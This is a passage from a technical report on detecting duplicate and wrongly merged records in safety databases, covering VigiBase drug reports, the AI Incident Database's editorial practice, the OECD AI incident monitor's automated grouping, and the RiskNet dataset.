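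An average duplication rate is a poor guide to how much duplicates distort safety signals. VigiBase's overall rate was 2.5%, but the rate was 5% for reports of deaths and 11% for reports from the literature. Duplicates are thus more common in the reports that reviewers are likely to take most seriously. They would be harmless if spread thinly over large case counts, but a rare harm may have only a handful of reports, so even a few duplicates could distort its count.

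It is much less clear how often duplicates change a conclusion across a whole database. Of the 58 papers in Kiguba and colleagues' review, 14 discuss the consequences of duplication, but the review gives only one example of a distorted signal, for the drug quinine. Janiczak and colleagues say only that removing duplicates imperfectly is "likely better than not attempting to remove them at all". The known cases are also a skewed sample, because Hauben's and Schilder's teams investigated only after a signal looked suspiciously large. A signal hidden by duplicates or false merges would not prompt such an investigation.

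A proper test would run the same search with and without the suspected duplicates and check both sets of results against known reactions. It should use only reports from before regulators confirmed each reaction, because publicity afterwards brings in more reports. The dataset by Kefala and colleagues could support such a test, because it gives the date each of 110,823 drug–reaction links entered the EU product information.

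### What false merges remove

The older version of vigiMatch would have cut one African country's reports by 30%, and almost all of the links it made were apparently false. If those losses were random, a drug with exactly three reports of a harm in that country would have a 66% chance of losing at least one and falling below the common rule's minimum of three.

vigiMatch compares only reports that share a drug and have reactions in the same broad body system, so its false merges remove reports from groups of similar reports about one drug. Reviewers need these groups to detect a signal, which probably makes real false merges more harmful than random ones. If a contaminated batch harmed five patients at one clinic in the same week, their reports would look a lot like duplicates, even though these are the reports that a safety reviewer most needs to see as five separate patients.

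Errors in duplicate detection also matter for human reviewers, who can find a signal even when a reaction isn't reported more often than expected. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to light in VigiBase, fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre still identified a signal in 2009 from 16 well-documented cases in eight countries. In four of these cases the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those four it came back when the patient started again.

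With so little evidence, one false merge could hide one of the two relapses, and one duplicate could make them look like three. Deleting a true duplicate can also do harm if the deleted copy was the only one to mention the relapse. Janiczak and colleagues have seen critical information appear in one report of a case but not in another, which is a good reason to combine the details of duplicates before counting them as one case.

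### Similar patients are not duplicates

Safety researchers also group reports to find patterns among different patients. A new syndrome may have no code of its own, so reporters list its symptoms separately. Fusaroli and colleagues mention oculo-muco-cutaneous syndrome, which affects the eyes, mucous membranes and skin. Searching for a syndrome's name misses the reports that list only its symptoms.

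Cluster analysis can help with this by grouping reports that list similar combinations of reactions, regardless of patient age or date. An analyst then looks at which reactions are typical of each group and reads the reports. Fusaroli and colleagues, most of whom work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, suggest this kind of method for finding case series worth investigating.

Duplicate detection and clustering both group similar reports, but ten reports linked as duplicates count as one patient, while ten clustered reports count as ten and may together reveal a new risk. The two methods also rely on different details. A batch number or an exact date of onset can show that two reports describe the same patient, but it says little about whether two patients have the same illness.

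Whether two reports describe the same patient has a correct answer, even if nobody can find it, but a cluster of similar reports has no single correct boundary, and its best size depends on the question. For tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for blood cancer, VigiBase has only 3 reports under the exact term "respiratory tract infection", against 2 expected. The excess is clear only in a wider group of terms that includes pneumonia and sinusitis, which has 109 reports against 83 expected. For the psoriasis drug efalizumab, the narrower group is more useful. There are 10 reports of one specific nerve disorder against 2 expected, but 23 reports of nerve disorders in general against 16 expected, a difference that could be chance.

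Duplicates should be linked before clustering, because copies of one report list nearly the same reactions and can form a convincing cluster. Clusters of reports about different patients can also mislead. Even with suspected duplicates excluded, VigiBase contains 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. Most date from 2018 and 2019, and 95% of the reports from those years list the same seven complaints, a combination that appears only six other times in the database.

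Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports probably came from a single court case. When they removed every report with all seven complaints, 67 remained against 97 expected, and the signal was gone. Treating the reports as hundreds of independent observations was a mistake, but if each claimant was a different patient, no duplicate detector could have corrected it without making false merges.

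## The AI Incident Database: editors assisted by similarity search

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Software suggests existing incidents that the report resembles, and a human editor decides whether it describes the same event as one of them. The database had reached 6,173 reports by 14 May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the organisation behind it. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new ones in three months, up from 109 in Atherton's roundup for February to April. The number of separate incidents is probably a little lower than 1,618, because editors sometimes retire duplicate numbers.

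The database is tiny by drug-safety standards. A new report needs only about 1,600 comparisons, one for each incident, so the software doesn't need blocking. If three in four new reports belong to an existing incident, a report has about a one-in-2,000 chance of belonging to any particular one before anyone reads it. On the scale used for drug reports, a match would need about 11 points to reach even odds, compared with about 30 in VigiBase. Deciding what counts as one event is the harder problem.

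### Reports, incidents and variants

The database keeps evidence and interpretation apart. A report is a source document, which editors store with its own title, author, date and text. An incident ID is the editors' own account of what happened. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe several kinds of record that affect how people count incidents:

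| Record | What it is | Does it add an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Report | An article, court filing, post or other source | No |
| Incident ID | A title, date, tags and a description of about 500 characters, written by editors | Yes |
| Variant | A distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident | No, unless editors decide to give it its own incident ID |
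| Issue | A hazard that has not yet led to a known harmful event | No |
| Duplicate mapping | A retired number that redirects to the record that replaced it | No |

An incident ID works much like a master case in EudraVigilance, adding a new summary while keeping the original reports intact. But a report in the AI Incident Database can belong to more than one incident. For example, the list of ten AI failures filed under the Ningbo incident could also be filed under the other nine without merging any of them. This removes one of the main dangers of the transitive rule.

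Variants exist because a popular AI system can fail many people in the same way. Editors don't have to write a full record for each variant, but an analyst who counts only incident IDs will miss the variants. The number of reports per incident isn't a good measure of press coverage, because the guide discourages editors from adding redundant syndicated copies.

### Same event or new event

Before creating an incident, an editor searches the existing ones for names, places, systems, court cases and distinctive phrases. If the report describes a known event, the editor adds it to that incident. If the event is new, the editor leaves the incident field blank on the submission form so that the database can create a new record. When it is unclear whether the event is new, the editor follows the guide's instruction, "do not guess", and keeps the report and asks for an editorial review.

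A later article, lawsuit, recall or apology is normally filed under the original incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is another report on the same incident or a response to it. The notice may share little wording with the first report and appear years later. One record added in mid-2026 concerns a Maryland woman whom police allegedly arrested in 2021 after a facial recognition error. An algorithm that compared only reports published within a few weeks of each other would miss such links.

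The date of the event is better evidence than the date of publication, but editors don't always know it. They use the date of the harmful event if they can, then the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a court filing or the first public report. At least three of the incidents in Atherton's list for May to July have no date. Another is dated 1 January 2020, which may be a placeholder for the year, like the 1 January dates that vigiMatch ignores.

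Some separate incidents look almost identical. Atherton's list includes these pairs:

| Incidents | What they share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 1477 and 1478 | Scammers used AI images of a missing dog to demand money for a vet in Florida | The dog, the owners, the city and about twelve weeks |
| 1515 and 1516 | AI-generated airport videos of Kosovo's diaspora voters | The voters supported the politician Albin Kurti in one set and opposed him in the other |
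| 1567 and 1568 | A delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago | The company that made the robot, and two days |

The titles of the two Kosovo incidents differ by one word. An embedding would probably place all three pairs close together, but merging any pair would be wrong. The robot crashes are not variants of each other either, because a variant must involve the same system. Editors can instead mark two incidents as related if they share something meaningful, such as an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit. The guide recommends this weaker link if the system behind either event is unknown.

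For a coordinated campaign, editors may create one record for the whole operation and another for an event within it. The event needs a date, victim, place, mechanism or consequence that is useful on its own, and editors should not create a record for every post or image. The same report can support both records. A separate record makes a notable event easier to find, but an analyst who counts both records will count some of the harm twice. Editors link the two as related incidents, so an analyst can correct for the overlap.

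The rules still leave a lot to editors' judgement. Incident 1547 covers Waymo robotaxis that entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, although an editor could reasonably have made a record for each state. Incident 1585 is a single record covering more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. In drug safety reporting, 8,000 patients harmed by one faulty batch would be counted as 8,000 separate cases.

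Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to research, and removing every duplicate would not change that. About 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election media there and then worked backwards through local coverage. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

### Similar names and irreversible merges

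Editors also have to match the names of companies, people and products. Each incident has tags for the system's developer, the organisation or person that used it, the harmed parties and the system itself, all drawn from a shared list of entities. If a company is on the list twice, its incidents will be split between two pages.

Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun, students at George Washington University, reported in *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation* (2025) that editors still did this matching by hand in early 2025. The students converted the names into embeddings and used the k-means algorithm to sort them into 100 groups. The groups followed expected patterns, but the students had to label them by hand and concluded that the method needed better tuning.

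This kind of grouping is more useful for finding types of entity than for finding duplicates, because k-means puts every name into one of a fixed number of groups, whether or not any two names refer to the same thing. Two chatbot companies may well belong in the same group, but merging their records would be wrong.

By October 2026, editors had a tool that suggests pairs of entities with similar names, using a threshold they can adjust. Atherton and McGregor warn that "similarity is not identity". Two names can score high because one is an alias of the other, but also because they belong to a parent company and its subsidiary, a company and its product, or two ministries with the same generic name in different countries. Editors are supposed to open both pages and compare the incidents before merging the entities.

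To merge two entities, an editor chooses which record to keep. The software replaces every reference to the other record and redirects its old address. Nobody can undo the merge through the ordinary interface. Suppose an editor wrongly merges a company that has 30 incidents with a similarly named company that has five. All 35 incidents now have the same tag, which no longer shows which five belonged to the second company.

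Repairing such a mistake may require restoring data from the database itself. According to the guide, editors should stop and preserve the affected records, because improvised repairs can make things worse.

Even a correct merge of two records for one company makes the remaining page list more incidents than before, although no new incidents have occurred. Researchers who compare companies or repeat an old analysis therefore need to know the date of the data. The guide describes merging in detail only for entities, but the database also keeps redirects for retired incident numbers.

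### The Oregon State similarity tool

*Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes a tool that three students at Oregon State University built to find incidents that resemble a new submission. The database held about 1,600 reports at the time. The tool passes the submission's text through Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, to get a single embedding for the whole text. It then uses cosine similarity to compare this embedding with one for each incident and returns the closest incidents.

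An incident's embedding is a weighted average of the embeddings of its reports. When editors add a report, the tool updates the average without reprocessing the older reports. It processes only the first 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, which was enough for almost every report in the database.

At launch, anyone who pasted at least 256 non-space characters into the submission form saw a box labelled "Semantically Related Incidents". Editors used the same system to check whether a submission was already in the database. The system did not link reports or decide that an incident was new.

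The students tested the tool by leaving reports out one at a time and checking whether it matched each to its own incident. It did about 94% of the time. An incident with only one report has nothing left to match once that report is removed, so this test cannot measure how the tool handles the first report of a new incident.

Broce and colleagues noticed that incidents with few reports seemed less likely to get high similarity scores. The averaging could explain this. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, any two reports of the same incident have a similarity of *r*, and a new report has a similarity of *s* with each of an incident's *n* reports. With equal weights, the new report's similarity to the incident's average is

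$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}}$$

If two reports of the same incident have a similarity of *r* = 0.8, a new report scores 0.80 against the right incident when that incident has only one report. If a different incident has 24 reports, each with a similarity of only 0.75 to the new one, their average scores 0.83, and the tool ranks the wrong incident first. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual articles, which makes an incident with many reports score higher against any new report on the same general subject.

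Under these assumptions, the tool is weakest when the second report of an event arrives. This is also when an editor most needs help, because missing the link creates a duplicate incident. The tool could avoid the problem by comparing the new text with individual reports and using the best match for each incident, although large incidents would still be more likely to score high because they contain more reports to match.

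The students also found that very short texts produced odd results, because Longformer represents a few sentences differently from a long article. The guide's instructions for finding an existing incident do not mention the tool. They warn against trusting search results and generated summaries without checking the source, and against concluding that an incident is missing before searching likely aliases and the latest copy of the data. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* describes a public map of all incidents that places those with similar report texts close together.

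### A newer model ranks the incidents

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested several methods on an October 2024 copy of the database. After removing issues, they had 3,805 reports and 815 incidents. Each method compared a report with the title and description of every incident and ranked the incidents from most to least similar. The researchers used three quarters of the data to fine-tune the language models, or train them further for this task, and used 475 reports for testing.

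The last column in this table can be calculated from the mean reciprocal rank, a measure that gives a full point when the right incident comes first, half a point when it comes second and a third of a point when it comes third:

| Method | Right incident in top 3 | Right incident in top 10 | Right incident ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model, title and description | 98% | 99% | 94–95% |
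| The same model, title alone | 77% | 86% | 64–67% |
| Keyword search with added machine-written queries | 70% | 79% | 57–60% |
| Best model that reads both texts together | 67% | 84% | 44–50% |
| Keyword search | 58% | 67% | 47–50% |

The full text helps because headlines can leave out names, as most of those about the Ningbo incident did. Unlike the Oregon State tool, the best model did slightly better on short descriptions than on long ones, possibly because long articles contain more background on other events. The correct incident was among the top three matches for 99% of short descriptions and 97% of long ones.

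It is less clear how much of the improvement over keyword search comes from embeddings. The researchers fine-tuned the embedding models on this database but gave no results for the same models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because they also fine-tuned the models that read both texts together, and those did much worse. The keyword search also differed from what editors do. It compared all the words, and an editor who searches for an unusual surname or a case number may find an incident that such a comparison misses.

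The test was probably easier than real editing because the model had already trained on reports of most of the incidents it had to find. The 475 test reports are an eighth of all reports, and the training set of about 2,855 is three quarters, so the researchers evidently split the collection by report. They do not mention keeping all the reports of an incident in the same set. Under a random split, if a test report is about an incident with five reports, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data. With two reports, the chance is 75%.

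In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on the oldest 571 training reports, then added the rest in chronological order in four steps. The first model's training data probably included no reports of many of the test incidents, but it still ranked the right incident in the top three 92% of the time. Training on reports of the same incidents therefore probably accounts for only part of the 98%.

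Russo and colleagues say that performance improves consistently with more data, but the share in the top three rose from 92% to 94%, fell to 88%, and then reached 95% in the last two steps. The last step used the whole training set, so its result should have been close to the main result of 98%, and the researchers do not explain why it was lower. The share in the top ten was 97.5% at both the first and last steps.

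The incident descriptions may also have made the task easier. Editors write them from the reports, so a test report may have been a source for the description it had to match. In practice, when a second report arrives, the description is based only on the first. The description may also lack the detail that separates two events, because the guide recommends a phrase such as "elderly scam victims" over the name of a private person who is not central to the story. Two voice-cloning scams could then fit the same description about equally well.

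### When no matching incident exists

The study's largest gap is that every test report had a matching incident. The system always ranks the known incidents, even when a report describes something new. The 98% figure is therefore a kind of recall, and the study does not measure how well the system detects new incidents.

New incidents are common. Each of the 815 incidents needed a first report, so roughly 21% of the 3,805 reports introduced a new incident when they arrived. The share seems to have risen since then. Between October 2024 and spring 2026, the database grew by about 650 incidents and 2,400 reports, or a little over one new incident for every four reports. (The two sets of figures may not treat issues in the same way, so this is a rough estimate.)

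Suppose 100 reports arrive and 21 of them describe new incidents. If an editor accepted the system's first choice each time, about 75 of the other 79 reports would be matched to the right incident and four to the wrong one. All 21 reports of new incidents would be wrongly filed under existing ones. The system's accuracy would be about 75%, compared with 95% on the task in the study.

A minimum similarity score could identify some of the new incidents, but the researchers did not test one. As with the FDA narratives, similar events would make it hard to choose a cut-off. The two Florida dog scams, for example, would probably get a high score. An editor can reject a bad suggestion by reading the two records, so it makes sense to use the system to find candidates. Russo and colleagues present it as an aid for editors and propose testing it in the editors' daily work, but had not yet done so.

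### Events without clear edges

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not settle which incident some reports belong to. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes several such cases, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families lost their children to foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm became part of the decisions, and the harm to families has no clear end date.

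The database treats the scandal as one incident. An editor could instead have recorded each family's case as a separate incident, which would make the number of victims easier to see but would require thousands of records. Similarity search can show that articles concern the same scandal, but editors must decide whether to count it as one incident or many.

Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem, because they change over time and spread across countries and platforms. The database has one record for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another for a deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The deepfake got its own record because there was enough reporting on it, so news coverage helps determine how many incidents the database contains. When journalists describe a campaign only as a whole, editors may not have enough detail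 to separate its parts.

Sources sometimes combine repeated accidents into one account before an editor sees them. Incident 711, for example, concerns a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes. If a regulator's document gives no details of the individual crashes, nobody can match them to separate news reports. Summary reports in MAUDE have the same problem.

An AI system used by millions of people can also repeat an error too often for anyone to record each instance. Google Translate, for instance, has produced gender-biased translations for many users. In the 2026 talk, McGregor said of AI misuse that "we are approaching an infinity". A database that tries to record every instance needs an efficient way to group them. If it includes only notable examples, its counts will depend on how those examples are selected.

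Some alleged harms have no identifiable individual victim. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted the election result. The editors recorded it as a harm to society, although it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. The incident has no patient, place or moment to compare with another report, so a later study of the same recommendations could be either new evidence about this incident or a new incident.

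Editors need to know which system was involved and roughly why it failed before they can call an event a variant, but these facts are sometimes missing. For example, lawyers who file invented citations often don't disclose which AI tool they used, and the guide forbids editors from guessing the developer. Two such filings may look like the same failure even though no one can show that they involved the same system.

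Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was involved at all. Editors may accept a video as a deepfake and later learn that the forensic analysis was wrong. If the remaining evidence is too weak to show that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection, so the number of incidents can fall even when none were duplicates.

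## The OECD monitor: automatic grouping of news about AI

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies almost entirely on software to collect news about AI, pick out stories of harm and group those that describe the same event. The OECD's published method does not include a check of the results by an editor. The monitor also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so.

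Automation makes the monitor much larger than the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor around May 2026, against 1,460 incidents in the database. By early December, the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Some of the difference between the monitor and the database comes from wider news coverage, and some from duplicates.

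### How Event Registry forms its clusters

The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Every later step starts from these groups. Event Registry's developers described their method in 2014 and 2015, so some details have probably changed since.

The software turns each article into a list of numbers based on its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in recent news. Names of people, places and companies count for much more than ordinary words, according to *Event Registry* (Leban, Fortuna and colleagues, 2014). This extra weight helps separate stories about different companies, but it could also group stories about two unrelated lawsuits against OpenAI in the same week.

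The software then uses cosine similarity to compare the article with the centre of each existing cluster. In the experiments reported in *News Across Languages* (Rupnik, Muhič and colleagues, 2015), an article joined the closest cluster if the similarity was above 0.4, and otherwise started a new one. From time to time the software also checks whether to split a cluster or merge two.

A cluster becomes an event only when it has enough articles. The minimum was five, not counting near-identical copies, in the version that Leban, Fortuna and colleagues describe in *Cross-lingual detection of world events from news articles*. If one local newspaper reported an AI failure and ten others reprinted the article, the story would not have become an event. Three articles in English and three in Spanish would not have been enough either, because the software clustered each language separately. The minimum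 may be lower now, since Event Registry's *What are events?* defines an event as a collection of "one or more news articles".

In the 2015 version, the software stopped comparing new articles with a cluster once the cluster's oldest article was more than four days old. This kept the search fast and prevented new articles from being added to old clusters. But a story in the news every day for two weeks would be split across three or four clusters.

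The software then joins clusters in different languages. For each article, it finds the ten most similar articles in every other language, and a trained model compares the clusters they belong to. Rupnik and colleagues tested this on 808 pairs of clusters in English, German and Spanish, about half of which described the same event, and the model was right about 89% of the time. All the pairs came from the software's list of candidates, so the result does not account for matches missing from that list.

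When the model used only the similarity between articles, it found 91% of the true matches if the two clusters together contained at least 20 articles, but 58% if they contained fewer. An AI incident that gets a little coverage in two countries is therefore more likely to be listed as two events than a widely covered one.

If Event Registry splits one incident into two clusters, a later step in the OECD's process may rejoin them, but no later step separates two incidents that Event Registry has put into one cluster.

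### From cluster to record

The OECD introduced its current method in November 2024 and has also been applying it to older records. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps and, in September 2025, named the models that carried them out.

The process starts with about 1,000 events a day that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, uses Event Registry's summary of each event to remove those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

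The models next label each article in the event the same way, using its text, and the event takes the most common label. If an event labelled as an incident has three articles and two of them describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. This step can correct a wrong label, but it does not test whether the articles describe the same event. If a cluster contains articles on two different deepfake scams, the models could label every article an incident, and the cluster would still count as one incident.

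Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software chooses by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The model does this when the event enters the monitor, so the summary reflects the first few days of coverage.

In the last step, the software looks for duplicates. It converts the new summary into an embedding and retrieves the ten existing records with the closest summaries. o3-mini then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event gets its own record. RiskNet works in a similar way, but with up to 300 candidates for each report.

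The OECD has changed the labels since then. In December 2026, the explanations beside the monitor's records also included "Beneficial Use" and "Complementary Information", a label for updates on past incidents and responses to them. The second label could prevent many duplicates, because a follow-up story no longer has to be recorded as a new incident. But it doesn't prevent all of them. A record dated 2 December 2026 lists as an incident Anthropic's use of about 500,000 pirated books to train Claude, a case Anthropic had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in 2025.

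### The four-day window

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage, and says that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Suppose a self-driving taxi injures a cyclist, a regulator opens an investigation six days later, and several magazines publish features on robotaxi safety after a month:

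| | Day 0: the crash | Day 6: the investigation | Day 30: the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event Registry | Starts a cluster | Has dropped the old cluster, so starts another | Starts a third, if there are enough articles |
| Likely label | Incident | Incident, because the articles retell the crash | Incident or hazard |
| Focus of the summary | The cyclist, the street and the company | The regulator and the company | Several crashes and the industry's response |
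| Comparison with the ten nearest records | No match, so a new record | May find the first record | Unlikely to match a single crash |
| Records so far | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

On day six, whether the investigation is grouped with the crash depends on the last step. The list has only ten places, and the crash may not be on it if the investigation's summary is more similar to those of other investigations. By day 30, keeping the records apart is arguably correct because the feature articles cover several crashes, although the crash still appears in more than one record.

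Something similar happened with reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The AI Incident Database groups its reports on the lawsuit under one incident, but the OECD's monitor has at least four records on the case.

The earliest entry, OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), dates from 27 August. OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) followed on 16 September, when parents of two teenagers appeared before Congress. In November, OpenAI's denial of responsibility led to OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). Raine's mother then campaigned for a law on chatbots, and the monitor added OECD's *ChatGPT Linked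 to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) in April, a year after the death.

The duplicate search could in principle have joined at least three of these, since the OECD mentions no time limit on it. It may have failed to join them because the September and November summaries leave out the name Raine, which would have been the best evidence of a match. The November summary refers only to "the parents of a 16-year-old".

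The monitor dates its records by the date of news coverage, so one death in April 2025 added to the counts for August, September and November 2025 and April 2026. An analyst reading the monthly totals would see four events spread over eight months.

### Stories about many events

Some records have the opposite problem and combine several events in one. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) counts as one incident but covers seven lawsuits, which allege four suicides and other harms. Less than three weeks later, the monitor added OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025), which summarises "multiple reports and lawsuits" without naming anyone involved. The two records probably overlap, and the second may also cover the Raine case.

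Mengesha and colleagues call records that cover several events composite narratives. Like the summary reports in the FDA's device database, they overlap with records of single events, and linking the two kinds would make the problem worse. If o3-mini linked the Raine lawsuit to the record of the seven other lawsuits, all eight would be treated as one incident.

Many hazard records are general warnings rather than reports of a distinct event. Of the 17 records at the top of the monitor's page in early December 2026, nine were hazards, and at least five of those were general warnings, from Elon Musk, the Greek prime minister, the Swiss financial regulator, Denmark's central bank and a former OpenAI researcher. The Swiss and Danish warnings both concern AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial sector. One could count them as two warnings or as one hazard, and a similarity score cannot determine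 which count is right.

### Accuracy tests

Before November 2024, the OECD's method looked for sentences that connected two names, such as "Tesla" and "Autopilot", with an AI incident. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, this method detected incidents with 89% precision and 90% recall. It was less accurate at classifying them, with 76% precision and recall for the severity of the harm and 57% for its type.

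None of these figures concerns grouping. The current methodology gives no accuracy figures for any step, so the OECD has apparently published no test of how often the monitor splits one incident into several records or merges different incidents into one. Outsiders can't easily run such a test either, because they can download only 100 records at a time.

Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless give some idea of the scale of the problem for one topic. They searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. A language model found 77 matching records from 2025. Three individual cases remained after the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates.

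This topic is probably an extreme example, because lawsuits, hearings and proposed laws bring old cases back into the news, while a fake photo of an actor may be forgotten within a week. The result still shows that the number of records can be a very poor guide to the number of cases. Researchers who want to count incidents may therefore have to regroup the records first, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did for *Whose Risks Count?*.

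### What a rising count can mean

Even with perfect grouping, a rise in the monthly count would be hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. One can write this as

$$\text{records}=\text{uses}\times\frac{\text{harms}}{\text{uses}}\times\frac{\text{records}}{\text{harms}}$$

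The last term includes the effect of duplicates. It rises when journalists report a larger share of the harms or when each reported harm produces more records.

To separate the terms, Mengesha and colleagues first define exactly what they want to count: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and classify the change:

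| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data are too weak to support a trend, the result is "unclassifiable".

For chatbots and self-harm, the researchers counted conversations. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results on how well its models responded. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots:

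| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

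By these estimates, total harm grew but the risk per conversation fell, so the researchers classified the trend as mitigating. The OECD's records increased almost tenfold, which on its own could suggest that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. By the formula above, records per harmful conversation rose almost sixfold. The comparison is loose because most of the records concern physical self-harm or lawsuits over it, but it suggests that reporting and duplication account for most of the increase in records.

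The estimates are rough. OpenAI's test results came from deliberately difficult conversations, so the 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. A simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates gave a 59% chance that the trend was mitigating, 32% that it was unclassifiable and 10% that it was escalating.

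The OECD tries to correct for growing media attention by showing incidents as a share of all AI news. The OECD says on its front page that incidents have become less common by this measure, even though they seem to get more attention. The share is useful for studying the media, but it depends on how much else journalists write about AI. More coverage of product launches would lower it even if the number of harms stayed the same.

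OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) instead sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and compares their shares of the coverage. It finds that some themes take up a growing share, some take up a declining share, and others come and go. Growth that affects every theme equally does not change these shares.

Uneven follow-up coverage skews each category's share of the records. Suppose child safety and deepfakes each have 100 incidents in a year. If lawsuits and hearings turn each child safety incident into four records, while each deepfake incident has only one, child safety will make up 80% of the records. Its share could also rise from one year to the next only because more old cases had reached court.

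### Overcounting and the lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the monitor gives a reasonable lower bound on the number of harms, despite the complaint that it counts some incidents several times. So many harms go unreported, they say, that even a database with duplicates probably contains fewer records than there are harms. The OECD took a similar view of underreporting when it launched the monitor, calling incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg" (OECD).

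The argument holds if underreporting outweighs duplication. If each reported incident has four records on average, the total is still a lower bound as long as the monitor picks up less than a quarter of all incidents. That seems likely for many kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages between a harm and a database entry, the first being that someone detects the harm and recognises AI as the cause. If half of all harms were lost at each stage, fewer than 2% would reach the database, and those would need more than 60 records each, on average, before the total exceeded the true number of harms.

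Treating the number of records as a lower bound works less well for dramatic events that nearly always make the news. Journalists probably report most fatal robotaxi crashes in the United States, and each crash may lead to a recall, an investigation and a trial, so the records could easily outnumber the crashes. For hazards, it is unclear what the total would be a lower bound on, because a general warning from a central bank, for example, is not an unreported harm.

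Lower bounds are also little help in measuring trends. The figures of 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025 may both be far below the true number of Americans whom chatbots harmed, and the ratio between them is very weak evidence of how fast that number grew.

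## Research datasets that group AI incident records by machine

Three research teams published studies in 2026 that required counting AI incidents rather than stories about them. One team grouped hundreds of thousands of news reports, another grouped the entries of three incident databases, and the third grouped a few hundred posts on the social network X. The teams used different grouping rules, and one saw the effects of a rule that was too loose.

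### RiskNet's pair classifier

RiskNet is by far the largest of the three datasets. Zhang and colleagues started from about 683 million records, mostly English-language news articles, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 777,100 that concerned a risk from AI. They grouped only about a third of these, because an article had to identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place. This filter should exclude most of the general warnings that appear as hazards in the OECD's monitor, but it also loses some real incidents. In a test on 2,000 articles, it found 76% of those that described a specific event.

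The remaining 264,776 reports form about 35 billion pairs. The two searches, by full text and by extracted details, retrieve at most 300 candidates for each report, so the program checks at most 79 million pairs, or about 0.2% of the total.

A trained classifier then estimates the probability that the two reports in a candidate pair describe the same incident:

$$P(\text{same incident})=\sigma(z_{\text{wide}}+z_{\text{deep}})$$

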